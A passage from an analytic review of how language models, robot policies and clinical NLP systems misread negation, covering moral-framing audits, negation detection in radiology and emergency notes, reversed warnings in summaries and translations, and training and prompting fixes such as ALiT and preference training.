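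Habit also matters in programming. According to *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), models followed more than 99% of the instructions that matched their usual way of writing code, but the rate was 9.3 points lower for instructions that went against it. The paper suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y". However, people usually forbid things a model would otherwise do, so prohibitions tend to go against its habits however they are worded. The paper recommends replacing a prohibition with explicit steps for the alternative, and Rana recommends not naming the forbidden word, but neither tested the advice.

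### Robots that act on the forbidden command

In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared negated and affirmative wordings of the same tasks. They used three vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written command into robot movements. They trained each model on demonstrations with affirmative commands only, then tested it in ten simulated scenarios with commands such as "pick up the drink that is not red".

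| Model | Affirmative commands | Negated commands | Best result on a single negated task | Negated commands, after training with NegaAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 71.1% | 1.1% | 8% | 57.8% |
| π0 | 68.2% | 15.4% | 52% | 63.3% |
| π0.5 | 92.8% | 2.6% | 12% | 88.5% |

They also tested π0.5 on a real robot arm, with 50 attempts at each negated command and 25 at an affirmative command for the same outcome:

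| Negated command | Successes | Affirmative command | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the meat and vegetables on the plates "without mixing them" | 9 of 50 | Put them "on separate plates" | 22 of 25 |
| Put a bowl in the microwave, except the stainless-steel one | 0 of 50 | Put the ceramic bowl in the microwave | 24 of 25 |
| Put the clothes in the basket, but not the socks | 4 of 50 | Put the shirt in the basket | 23 of 25 |
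| Put everything in the cabinet except the diamond | 1 of 50 | Put everything away but leave the diamond on the table | 22 of 25 |
| Hand over some tableware, but not the knife | 17 of 50 | Hand over the spoon | 24 of 25 |

These failures are misreadings by the test of rewording, because the robot separated the food when the command described the result without a negation. But the robot had been trained on all the affirmative commands and none of the negated ones, so some of the difference may come from unfamiliar wording. An affirmative command that was also new to the robot, such as "Give the meat and the vegetables a plate each", would have been a useful control.

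The robot probably failed because each negated command resembles the wrong training command. It had learned to put the stainless-steel bowl in the microwave, and the negated command names the same bowl and the same appliance. Likewise, "without mixing them" is close to the training command "mixing them together". The robot seems to have matched the familiar words and ignored the small ones that reversed their meaning. Unfamiliarity alone wouldn't produce results this bad, because a robot that chose between the two bowls at random would have succeeded about half the time, not zero times out of 50.

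NegaAlign, Li and colleagues' remedy, adds small trainable layers to the model and leaves the rest unchanged. Each training example links a negated command to an acceptable affirmative one and to the command it rules out. The layers learn, for instance, to make the internal representation of "any food except the chips" resemble that of a command to serve the fries. A separate component learns to turn this adjustment off when a command has no negation. The method needs no new demonstrations, yet for π0.5 it worked as well as training on demonstrations of the negated commands, which gave 88.6%. On the real robot, it raised success on the food-sorting command from 9 of 50 to 40 of 50.

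This success is limited because Li and colleagues tested the same negated commands they had used to train the new layers. The robot could have learned that one particular sentence means "serve the fries" without learning what "except" means in other sentences.

Rewriting each command with a second model, Qwen3-VL-2B, was less effective, with a success rate of 55.7% for π0.5. Qwen3-VL-2B correctly turned "the drink that is not red" into "the green drink", but its misreading of "place any food except the chips on the plate" is visible in the rewritten command, "place any food on the plate", which omits the exception.

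### Agreeing that someone "should not"

Moral questions also use the language of prohibition, but they test a model's opinion rather than its obedience. A model that rejects "They should not rob the store" might still obey an order not to help with a robbery. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), Elkins and Chun had 23 models agree or disagree with proposals about 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford his daughter's surgery and could easily rob a store. Elkins and Chun ran a similar audit of 16 models in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026).

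Both audits counted agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the action. Each cell below shows the endorsement rate, averaged over all dilemmas, first for the 23-model audit and then for the 16-model audit.

| Proposal, in the robbery example | Small open models | US commercial models | Chinese commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They should rob the store" | 29%, 24% | 25%, 25% | 31%, 37% |
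| "They should not rob the store" | 80%, 77% | 40%, 34% | 27%, 21% |
| They should save their daughter even if they must rob the store | 46%, 31% | 34%, 32% | 34%, 39% |
| They should not save their daughter if they must rob the store | 97%, 100% | 61%, 57% | 49%, 44% |

The two audits use the same dilemmas, proposals and response format, and all but one of the models in the smaller audit also appear in the larger one, so their similar results are not independent confirmation. Both audits report a statistically significant effect of wording in 61.9% of model–dilemma combinations, which suggests that they also share some data or analysis.

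The 80% figure comes from small models answering "disagree" to 80% of the "should not" proposals. They also disagreed with 71% of the "should" proposals, so the figure doesn't mean that they approve of robbery when someone adds "not". They mostly answered "disagree" whatever the wording, which resembles the yes/no bias that Hasan and colleagues found in questions about logic. The models may have ignored the "not", or they may have favoured one answer. Adding uncontroversial proposals, such as "They should thank the nurse", would help to tell these explanations apart, because a model biased towards "disagree" would reject those too.

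"Disagree" was also ambiguous. Someone who thinks a tax protest is permissible but not obligatory can reject "They should not withhold their taxes." The prompt also didn't say what the model was agreeing or disagreeing with, so a model could write "disagree" to mean that it disagreed with the robbery. The 97% figure is also hard to interpret because disagreeing with the proposal not to save the daughter may only mean that her parents should save her, perhaps in some other way.

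Elkins and Chun had two people code 198 responses from the 16-model audit, using the models' written reasons as well as their one-word decisions. The formula had counted 102 of these responses as endorsements, but 39 of them were not, and in 25 of those 39 the model opposed the action. The share of false endorsements was 46% for the last proposal in the table. Only one of the 198 responses called the action permissible but not required, so the main problem was a decision that didn't match the model's reasons. These mismatches occurred in 32% of the coded responses from small open models and in less than 5% of those from commercial models.

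The corrected endorsement rates across all models were 34% for "should", 26% for "should not" and 42% for the last proposal. These are rough estimates from a small sample, but they show little of the large reversal in the original figures. The reversal that remains is still a fault, because a user who sees only "disagree" may take it as advice to go ahead.

The averages for commercial models also hide some large effects. In the robbery dilemma, the US models' endorsement rate, calculated with the uncorrected formula, rose from 40% with "should" to 98% with "should not". The response format may have made such errors more likely, because models had to give their decision before their explanation. Reasoning beforehand seems to help. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 varied by an average of 20 percentage points across the four proposals, versus 47 for the version without reasoning, although the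 two versions may differ in other ways.

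## Clinical text and safety warnings

Medical text depends on negation more than most writing does, and a model that drops a "no" can change a patient's treatment. If a radiologist's "no fracture" becomes "fracture," a patient who could have gone home may be put in a cast.

### Why clinical notes contain so many negations

Doctors diagnose partly by ruling conditions out, so they record what they did not find as well as what they did. In *Evaluation of Negation Phrases in Narrative Clinical Reports*, Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001) used a program to detect negation in 42,160 reports from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. Depending on the type of report, the program marked between 39% and 83% of the symptoms, findings and diseases as absent. About 95% of fracture mentions were negated. Physicians who checked a sample agreed with 97% of the negations the program had marked,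 but the study didn't measure how many the program missed.

Seven phrases accounted for 90% of the negations, and "no" alone accounted for about half. The use of other phrases varied with the kind of report. "Denies" made up 21% of the negations in emergency reports but did not occur in radiology reports. "No evidence" made up 27% of the negations in chest X-ray reports and only 3% in emergency reports.

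These phrases differ in strength. "Denies chest pain" relies on the patient's account. "No evidence of infarct" means the scan didn't show an infarct (tissue death from a blocked blood supply), which is weaker than saying there isn't one. "Infarct cannot be excluded" combines two negative expressions but means roughly "possible infarct".

A program that counts negative words would misread "cannot be excluded". Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) labelled it as a possible finding in their study of radiology reports, *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*. But they labelled "No CT evidence of acute infarct" as negative even when the radiologist went on to suggest an MRI scan "to exclude" a very recent one. Both cases use a form of "exclude", but only the first should trigger an alert.

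### How NegEx finds triggers and scope

The program used in Pittsburgh was a version of NegEx, which Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001) describe in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*. NegEx has no knowledge of grammar. It works through each sentence in three steps:

1. Another program marks the findings and diseases in the sentence, using a standard medical vocabulary.
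2. NegEx looks for trigger phrases such as "no", "denies", "without" and "no evidence of". It ignores phrases that only look like denials, such as "gram negative" (a type of bacteria) and "not ruled out".
3. It marks a finding as absent if no more than five words separate it from the trigger. Most triggers come before the finding, but a few, such as "unlikely", come after it.

In "The patient denied experiencing chest pain on exertion", only one word separates "denied" from "chest pain", so NegEx correctly marks the pain as absent. But the five-word window is a crude measure of scope. In "The chest X-ray showed no infiltrates and EKG revealed sinus tachycardia", only four words separate "no" from "sinus tachycardia" (a fast heartbeat), so the rule would wrongly mark the tachycardia as absent along with the infiltrates.

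Chapman and colleagues tested NegEx on 1,000 sentences that physicians had labelled. It found 77.8% of the absent findings, and 84.5% of the findings it marked as absent really were. An older program, which had six triggers and negated everything up to the end of the sentence, found 88.3% of the absent findings, but only 68.4% of those it marked as absent really were. A wider scope catches more of a long list such as "no fever, chills, nausea, vomiting, cough or rash", but it also marks as absent more findings that the doctor affirmed.

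"Not" was especially difficult for NegEx. Of the findings it marked as negated because of that word, only 58% were actually negated. "We did not detect an infection" means that the doctors found no infection, but "We did not treat the infection" means that the patient has one. The two sentences have the same structure, so a program needs to know what "detect" and "treat" mean to tell them apart. Other sentences imply that a condition is absent without using a negation word. The physicians judged that "She received a Hepatitis vaccine" implies that the patient doesn't have hepatitis, and NegEx missed it.

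ConText, an extension of NegEx, replaced the five-word window. *ContextD*, a study of a Dutch version, explains that a trigger's scope runs to the end of the sentence unless a word that ends the scope appears first. Long sentences still cause errors. In *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts*, a later evaluation, scope errors made up 41% of the rule-based method's false positives, and some of them occurred because its list of scope-ending words lacked one meaning roughly "but".

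### What a reversal costs

A missing negation is harder to notice than most errors in a text. A misspelt drug name looks wrong, and a sentence about the wrong organ seems out of place. But if "no fracture of the left wrist" loses its "no", the phrase is still fluent, on topic and correct in every other detail. A reader can detect the error only by checking the original or the patient, and the phrase now supports the opposite action.

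The two directions of error have different costs, and the density of negation makes one of them far more common. Assume that a hospital's reports mention fractures 10,000 times a year and that a model reverses 1% of the mentions, whether they affirm a fracture or deny one. Both figures are assumptions for illustration. If 95% of the mentions are denials, as in Pittsburgh, the model makes two kinds of error:

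- It turns 95 of the 9,500 denials into fractures that don't exist.
- It turns 5 of the 500 real fractures into denials.

The model would report 590 fractures, and 95 of them, or 16%, would be false, even though it handled 99% of the mentions correctly. Someone would have to check each false report, and staff who see too many false alarms may stop trusting the alerts. Weng and colleagues call this the "cry-wolf" effect and mention that up to 40% of highlighted terms can be false positives. The five missed fractures could leave patients untreated. The 99% accuracy figure doesn't show how many fractures are falsely reported or how many are missed.

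### Marking negations in radiology reports

Weng and colleagues tested how well language models filter out denied findings before an alert system sees them. They used 6,000 English-language reports from three branches of a hospital in Taiwan, with 4,200 for training, 600 for deciding when to stop training and 1,200 for testing. Each model had to remove passages that denied a finding and keep everything else. The score covers 12 terms that trigger alerts, such as "bleeding", "fracture" and "tumor". About half of the 2,385 occurrences of these terms in the test reports were in passages that the models were supposed to remove.

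The main measure, F1, combines two others. Precision is the share of the removed terms that the model was right to remove. Recall is the share of the terms it should have removed that it did remove. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For example, a precision of 96.3% and a recall of 98.5% give an F1 of 0.974. The formula doesn't include terms the model correctly kept, so a model can't get a high score just by leaving most of the text alone.

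That example matches OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Chat, which saw ten labelled reports in its prompt. The researchers gave the same prompt to Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus. They also trained three much smaller BERT-family models on all 4,200 human-labelled training reports. The table gives each small model's better result. Its last two columns are approximate counts calculated from the published F1 and recall figures.

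| Model | F1 | Recall, ordinary negation (982 terms) | Recall, symbols and shorthand (169 terms) | Recall, speculation (9 terms) | Denied findings left in | Other findings removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 0.974 | 98.8% | 97.2% | 92.6% | 17 | 44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.957 | 97.4% | 81.5% | 100% | 57 | 42 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.950 | 94.9% | 93.7% | 92.6% | 61 | 54 |
| BERT | 0.985 | 99.5% | 96.8% | 88.9% | 11 | 24 |
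| Bio_ClinicalBERT | 0.984 | 99.3% | 96.8% | 100% | 12 | 25 |
| ALBERT | 0.982 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 77.8% | 15 | 27 |

Ordinary negation uses words, as in "without displacement". Symbols and shorthand, such as "(–) Metastasis" and "Dense MCA sign: No", caused most of Gemma's missed negations. "Speculation" means remarks such as the suggested MRI scan, which do not point to an abnormal finding. The speculation column covers only nine cases, so the differences in it mean little. None of the alert terms in the test reports had a negative prefix, as in "nontumoral", so the study can't show whether how tokenizers split such words causes errors in practice.

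The gap between GPT-5.3 Chat and the best small model is only about 0.01, but the last column makes it more important. GPT-5.3 Chat left in only about six more denied findings than BERT, but it removed about 44 findings that the radiologist had affirmed or left open, compared with BERT's 24. Each of these removals would be a missed alert, the more dangerous kind of error. Some may have come from editing errors rather than misread negations.

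BERT did very well on this task, even though models of its kind were largely insensitive to negation in the tests of 2020. Those models had only been pretrained, whereas BERT was then trained on thousands of labelled examples of the task. The small models are also far cheaper to run. ALBERT processed the 1,200 test reports in under a minute for about one cent, while GPT-5.3 Chat took 35 minutes and cost about $22. With 840 or fewer training reports, however, the small models were not significantly better than any of the three large ones.

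All the reports came from one hospital group, so the trained models had already been trained on the same radiologists' writing habits, an advantage they would lose elsewhere. The scores also don't measure whether a model found the exact boundaries of each negation. A model passes if it removes the word "thrombosis", even if it gets the end of the negation wrong.

### Answering questions about treatments that don't work

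Results look much worse when models answer medical questions instead of marking passages. For *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, Wang and Chen (2026) had GPT-4o turn passages from 289 guideline documents, published by US insurers and professional societies, into 10,456 questions with the possible answers "yes", "no" and "no evidence". GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, answered 56.3% of all questions correctly but only 31.6% of those whose answer was "no", slightly below the 33% expected from guessing.

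One question asked whether dry needling, a treatment with thin needles, adds any benefit to physical therapy for chronic neck pain. According to the guideline, it "provides no added benefit", but the model answered "yes". Wang and Chen present this as a failure to interpret negative language, and they found such failures especially common with double negations and complex phrases.

But the model probably never saw that sentence. In the main test, the prompt contained only the question. Wang and Chen supplied source text in some later runs, but those used questions from systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies. The prompts in their 2025 preprint of the study are consistent with this. So GPT-4o-mini may have answered "yes" without misreading a "no", either because it didn't know the guideline's conclusion or because most treatments that people ask about have some effect.

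The low score also combines two kinds of mistake. Of the 1,450 questions whose answer was "no", the model answered 458 correctly, 751 with "no evidence" and 241 (17%) with "yes". Only the "yes" answers reversed the guideline's conclusion. However, when the model gave a definite answer, it leaned towards "yes", getting 34% of the "no" questions wrong but only 9% of the "yes" questions.

"No" and "no evidence" are easy to confuse because they differ in the scope of the negation. "No" means there is evidence that the treatment does not help, while "no evidence" means there is no evidence that it helps, so it might still work. Human reviewers also disagreed about this distinction. They agreed with 85% of a sample of the generated questions and answers, and much of the variation between them came from how one reviewer applied the two labels.

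Newer models did better on "no" questions, at least on the 8,530 questions from systematic reviews. This table gives the share of correct answers:

| Right answer | GPT-4o-mini, guidelines | GPT-4o-mini, reviews | GPT-5, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 78% | 75% |
| No | 32% | 40% | 65% |
| No evidence | 61% | 17% | 37% |
| All questions | 56.3% | 60.3% | 67.8% |

The gap between "yes" and "no" questions shrank from 38 points with GPT-4o-mini to 10 with GPT-5. GPT-5 still sometimes treated "no" and "no evidence" as interchangeable, or took a phrase like "no significant" to mean a negative result when the numbers were positive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-v3 gave the same answer to only 66.8% of the guideline questions, so they could both have been right on at most that share.

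Scores were much higher on a third set of questions, drawn from the American Heart Association's recommendations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 97.0% and GPT-4o-mini about 94%. These scores don't measure how well the models handle negation. Each question asked whether evidence supported a recommendation, and the reported errors imply that the right answer was always "yes", so a model that answered "yes" every time would have scored 100%.

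### Why marking is easier than answering

The F1 scores for radiology reports and the accuracy on guideline questions come from different models and measure different things, so the gap between them does not measure how much harder it is to answer questions correctly than to recognise negations. Some gap is still likely, because models in general tests also recognised negations more reliably than they applied them.

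A model can mark "no fracture" as negated using only the passage it is given, where the negating word is usually close to the finding. When it answers a question without the source, it has to recall what the research found, including whether the result was positive or negative. Any association it has learned between a treatment and its benefits makes it more likely to answer "yes".

When Wang and Chen added the right review's abstract to the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the review questions rose from 60.3% to 91.6%. They estimated a rise from 67.8% to 93.2% for GPT-5, based on a retest of 500 questions it had got wrong. Missing knowledge is a better explanation for most of the original errors than misread negations, because adding more text with negations in it would not have helped this much if misreading them had been the main problem.

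Even with the source text, a model must do more than detect a negation to answer a question about it. Suppose a doctor asks "Can this patient have contrast dye?" and the note reads "denies any previous reaction to contrast". The model has to recognise the denial and then work out that, in this respect, the absence of a reaction favours "yes".

### Emergency notes and whole patient records

General-purpose models do not always do well even at marking negations. *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection* (Diaz Ochoa, Layer and colleagues, 2025) compared three models on emergency notes from a hospital in Stuttgart. Privacy rules kept the notes on the hospital's own servers, which excluded the large commercial models. A German medical version of BERT, trained on the hospital's own labelled notes, reached an F1 of 0.84 for finding negations. GLiNER,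 a small model that finds items from a description without special training, reached 0.35, and Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter chat model from 2024, reached 0.25.

Mistral-Nemo's low score came mainly from missed negations. It found just 16% of them, but 60% of those it listed were correct. It may have understood the other 84%, because the prompt asked for symptoms, body parts and negations in a single list, and a model could easily leave out the word "no" while understanding "no dyspnea". The trained model also had the chance to learn the annotators' conventions, which were hard to guess. Before the two annotators agreed on rules, they reached an F1 of only 0.72 across all the categories. The validation set had only about 22 notes, so the exact scores are uncertain, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

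Larger models can perform about as well as carefully written rules. *Automating clinical phenotyping using natural language processing* (Schmidt, Ibing and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4 with a rule-based program for sorting patients with Crohn's disease, a bowel inflammation, by their complications. In detecting a narrowed bowel, a fistula or an abscess from single notes, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.90 and the rules had 0.92. The rules for this task took about two months to write, while GPT-4's prompt took about a day. Negation caused some of the rule-based program's errors, mostly in complex sentences.

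Both methods did worse when they had to combine all of a patient's notes. F1 fell to 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.58 for the rules, and more than half of the patients the rules flagged had no complication according to the manual review. Much of this was unrelated to negation, because some documents were missing and some complications began after the period the manual review covered.

Combining notes also makes rare errors add up. The rule-based program gave each patient the most severe label found in any note, so one misread denial was enough to create a complication. The patients had an average of 85 notes each. Assume, again only for illustration, that a method wrongly finds a complication in 1% of a healthy patient's notes and that these errors are independent. The chance of at least one false complication is then

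1 − 0.99⁸⁵ ≈ 57%.

Errors in real notes are not independent, because doctors often copy text from one note to the next. But the calculation shows why a method can be excellent on single notes and still be mediocre when judged per patient.

### Reversed and omitted warnings

When a model rewrites a text for a patient, it can omit a warning or reverse it. If it leaves out the whole sentence "Do not take ibuprofen with this medicine", the patient doesn't learn of the danger and might take ibuprofen. If it leaves out only the "not", the patient reads an instruction to take it.

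*Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* documents a reversal in a model's summary of a report on thrombectomy, a procedure that removes a blood clot from an artery in the brain. The summary described a successful procedure as unsuccessful. Four of the models had hallucination rates of 23% to 25%, where a hallucination is a statement that the source doesn't support. The most common kind, at 45%, was the wrong side of the body. Some of these errors may also be reversals, but a model that names a side when the report gives none has invented a detail.

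Omissions seem to be more common than hallucinations in clinical notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. The clinicians judged 44% of the hallucinations, or about one sentence in 150, serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review, points out that leaving out a contraindication (a reason not to give a patient a treatment) may do as much harm as inventing a fact.

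The omission and hallucination rates don't count reversals separately. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of generated discharge instructions, defines an omission as the absence of important information from the source, and a hallucination as information that the source neither contains nor implies. If a warning not to take ibuprofen with a medicine becomes "Take ibuprofen with this medicine", the error fits both definitions, because the prohibition is missing and the new instruction has no basis in the source. Some studies, such as *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, add a category for inaccuracies. Reversals fit better there, but they are combined with errors such as a wrong dose. That study found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, which doesn't rule out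 a few very harmful ones.

According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summarisation, a review of 30 such studies found only one that analysed the risks to patient safety.

Translation studies have better data on harm, though they too combine reversals with other errors. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (2025), professional translators scored 148 sections of hospital discharge instructions in each language without knowing who or what had translated them. These are the shares of sections with an error that could affect the patient's care:

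| Language | AI translation | Professional translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

These figures are upper limits on how many sections contained a reversed instruction, provided the translators noticed every reversal and counted it as serious. For Spanish, the limit is low and no higher than for professional translations. For Somali, it is too high to show how common reversals were, but the translations were unsafe whether or not reversals were the cause.

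Other results look more favourable. *Beyond translation*, a review, describes a 2025 study by Kong and colleagues in which GPT-4 and Google Translate each translated over 90% of the sentences in discharge instructions accurately into Spanish and Chinese. For Russian, accuracy was about 89% with GPT-4 and 80% with Google Translate, and up to 6% of the sets of instructions contained a potentially harmful error. One study counted sentences and the other counted sections, which explains some of the apparent conflict between their figures for Chinese. If each sentence has a 95% chance of being right, a section of ten sentences has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error. Patients have to follow the whole set of instructions, so the rate per section is closer to the risk they face.

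## Training, prompting and testing against negation errors

A hospital that finds reversed instructions in a model's output can retrain the model, change its prompts or check the text before a patient sees it. Researchers have measured how well some of these remedies work, but mostly on short questions and often with small or old models. The hospital would still need to test the finished system on its own material.

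### Training a stronger correction

Yoon and colleagues found that a negation usually shifts a model away from its original answer, but often not far enough. Their remedy, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), trains the model to shift further, especially when it was confident in the original answer.

The method works on logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. A frozen copy of the model processes both the plain question and the negated one, and the training target is

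target logits = plain logits + β × (negated logits − plain logits).

With β at 1, the target is the model's ordinary response to the negated question. A larger β exaggerates the change the negation made. ALiT uses the smallest β, from 1 up to a cap of 20, at which another token leads the original answer by as much as the original answer led the next-best token on the question without the negation.

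Here is the calculation with hypothetical logits for "What is the capital of Spain?" and its negation:

| Answer | Plain question | Negated question | Change | Target with β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 10 | 8.5 | −1.5 | 4 |
| Paris | 6 | 6.5 | +0.5 | 8 |
| Lisbon | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

On the plain question, "Madrid" leads "Paris" by 4 points. The negation cuts the lead to 2, so the model still answers "Madrid". Each unit of β removes 2 points, so β must be 4 to turn the lead of 4 into a deficit of 4. If these were the only possible answers, the target would give "Paris" a probability of 94% and "Madrid" 2%. If "Madrid" had led by 8 and the negation had the same effect, β would have to be 8 to turn that lead into a deficit of 8.

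The model then learns to match the target probabilities for the first token of its answer, while a second term in the loss penalises changes in how it answers plain questions. Nobody has to supply an alternative answer, because the target is based on how the negation shifts the model's own probabilities. However, ALiT can only amplify a shift that is already in the right direction. If the negation doesn't make the original answer less likely relative to any other, β stays at 1 and the model learns nothing new from that question.

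Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 question pairs from PopQA and compared ALiT with three standard methods, all with the same protection for plain questions:

- Supervised fine-tuning makes a replacement answer more probable. The replacement comes from another question of the same type, so the negated question about Spain might get "Lima".
- Unlikelihood training makes the original answer less probable and doesn't specify a replacement.
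- DPO treats the borrowed answer as the chosen response and the original answer as the rejected one.

These results are for the five benchmarks the researchers did not use for training. The fourth column is the product of the second and third. Diversity is 100% minus the share of the most common answer within a category, averaged over categories.

| Method | Answers that changed | Changed answers of the right kind | Changed and of the right kind | Answer diversity | General ability |
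|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.9% | 96.6% | 45% | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 83% | 76.3% | 77.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 86% | 39.1% | 77.0% |
| Unlikelihood training | 89.4% | 57.7% | 52% | 84.5% | 78.0% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 52% | 83.7% | 77.4% |

### Why "a different answer" is a poor target

DPO raised the share of questions with a suitable new answer only from 45% to 52%. It brought the answer change rate close to its maximum, but almost half of the new answers were not of the right kind.

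A correct answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?" must name a city other than Madrid. Unlikelihood training only teaches a model to avoid "Madrid", so a reply that isn't a city at all fully satisfies the objective. DPO also provides a suitable alternative, such as "Lima", but the model can widen the margin between "Lima" and "Madrid" just by making "Madrid" very improbable. Through likelihood displacement, the lost probability may go to other words instead of "Lima".

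Supervised fine-tuning kept the answers in the right category but taught the model to repeat a few of them. On PopQA, the most common answer in a category made up an average of about 92% of the model's predictions. When the original answer was not the model's usual replacement, this training raised the answer change rate from 53.2% to 94.8%. When it was, the rate fell from 34.2% to 18.8%, so the model got worse in the cases where it must account for what the question excludes.

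ALiT raised the rate in both groups, to 67.1% and 40.2%. Both are well below ALiT's overall rates of 85% and 97%, so this breakdown must cover different questions or weight them differently. The breakdown still suggests that ALiT only partly fixes the reliance on favourite answers.

None of these measures checks whether the new answer is true. The training and test questions also have the same form, and Yoon and colleagues trained only one model. ALiT is a promising fix for repeated answers, but there is no evidence yet that it helps a model obey a prohibition or summarise a medical note.

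### Earlier training methods

An older approach teaches negation using the way sentences follow one another in ordinary text. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) further pretrained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model from Meta, on two tasks. In the first, the model is given a sentence such as "The computer screen stayed blank" and predicts whether the next one contains a negation. In the second, it predicts whether a given sentence comes next. For the same example, the true continuation is "It didn't display any images", and the false one is "It displayed some images". The model must use polarity to tell them apart, because they differ in little else.

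Rezaei and Blanco used simple grammatical rules to produce the false continuations from Wikipedia text, and the rules were right in 96 of 100 sampled cases. They had first tried GPT-4 and Llama 2, but these models kept making other edits that preserved the original meaning, perhaps because they had been trained to avoid writing falsehoods.

The main test was CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain negations. It includes edited versions of each passage that paraphrase the negation, change its scope or remove it. Training on the second task raised RoBERTa-base's accuracy from 48.2% to 57.3%. A stricter measure, the share of questions it got right for every version of the passage, rose from 2.4% to 17.6%. For the larger RoBERTa model, accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.0% and the stricter measure from 29.6% to 34.0%.

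Tan and Blanco followed up with more than 200 negative expressions and small Llama models. They reported a bigger gain for RoBERTa-large, from 54.1% to 68.0%, but most of it probably has little to do with negation. Further training on affirmative sentences alone raised the model's score to 63.9%, and Rezaei and Blanco had already reached 64.9% without any further pretraining. Llama 3.2 3B's gain on CondaQA was less than a point and not statistically significant, but it gained 11 points on an inference test about scope and up to 10 on NeQA. On a test of choosing between two documents, its score rose from 47.8% to about 51%, roughly chance level.

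Search tools that compare vectors need a different fix. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) used a language model to generate varied examples of negation and hedging, then trained text encoders to tell them apart. It reports large gains on negation benchmarks without a loss of general ability.

Preference training can also teach a model to obey a prohibition, if the pairs isolate the right difference. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024), Castricato, Lile and colleagues generated 162,000 conversations in which a chatbot eventually mentions a forbidden subject, such as a competitor's product. A model then rewrote the last reply to avoid the subject and return to a permitted one. DPO used the rewritten reply as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. The table shows how often each model mentioned the subject in conversations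 designed to bring it up:

| Model | No prohibition | Told to avoid the subject |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 7B, after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes 13B, after training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Before training, prohibiting a subject had no useful effect on the OpenHermes models. After training, the prohibition halved the mentions, even for subjects absent from the training data. Without a prohibition, the models mentioned the subjects as often as they had before training, which shows that they had learned to follow the instruction rather than to avoid the subjects. DPO probably worked better here than in the ALiT comparison because the chosen response was a sensible reply to the same conversation, not an answer borrowed from another question.

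The true failure rate may be somewhat lower than 15%, because the scoring counted any direct or indirect mention of the subject as a failure, which could include a polite refusal that named it. Castricato and colleagues did not test bans on several subjects at once or on a whole category.

A model may also learn a prohibition too broadly. Stephan et al. (2024), in *RLVF*, generated preference data showing both when feedback applies and when it doesn't, which reduced overgeneralisation by 30%. By 2026, the general-purpose models that Vasileva tested almost always avoided a single forbidden word, so models may no longer need separate training to follow a simple ban.

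### Warning the model about negation

Adding a warning to the prompt is much cheaper than training, but the gains are small and unreliable. Barreto and Jana (2025), in *This is not a Disimprovement*, had five small models judge about 90,000 sentences from García-Ferrero and colleagues' test as true or false. They tried two warnings and two descriptions of the model as an expert. Two of the models stayed near 50%, the level of guessing, whatever the prompt. The others scored as follows:

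| Addition to the prompt | Qwen1.5 1.8B | Granite 3.0 2B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 57.8% | 66.9% |
| Pay attention to negation and to sentences that don't make sense | 53.0% | 60.9% | 68.6% |
| Pay attention to words like "not", "no" and "never" | 50.0% | 60.3% | 66.3% |
| You are a linguistic expert | 51.9% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| You are an expert in analysing negations | 50.7% | 59.2% | 64.7% |

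The largest gain was 3.2 points, and more than half of the additions in the table lowered accuracy. Swapping the order of the warning and the question lowered one Qwen1.5 model's score by 2.4 points and raised another's by 2.2, so a helpful warning may stop working if someone rearranges the prompt.

Barreto and Jana also report that Granite's score rose from 7% to 32% on sentences that the test negates with misleading, unrelated words. That is still worse than guessing. GPT-2 Large scored 86% on the same sentences but only 50% overall, which suggests that most of these sentences have the same right answer. Granite may therefore have become less biased towards the wrong answer without understanding the sentences any better.

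### Rewording the instruction

Developers can also reword prompts to remove negation. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts in software, found that about 31% contained at least one negative instruction. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) recommends stating the desired result, such as "Answer in three concise bullets" instead of "Do not make the answer verbose", and keeping prohibitions for firm limits, such as not inventing citations. The tutorial does not measure the effect of this advice.

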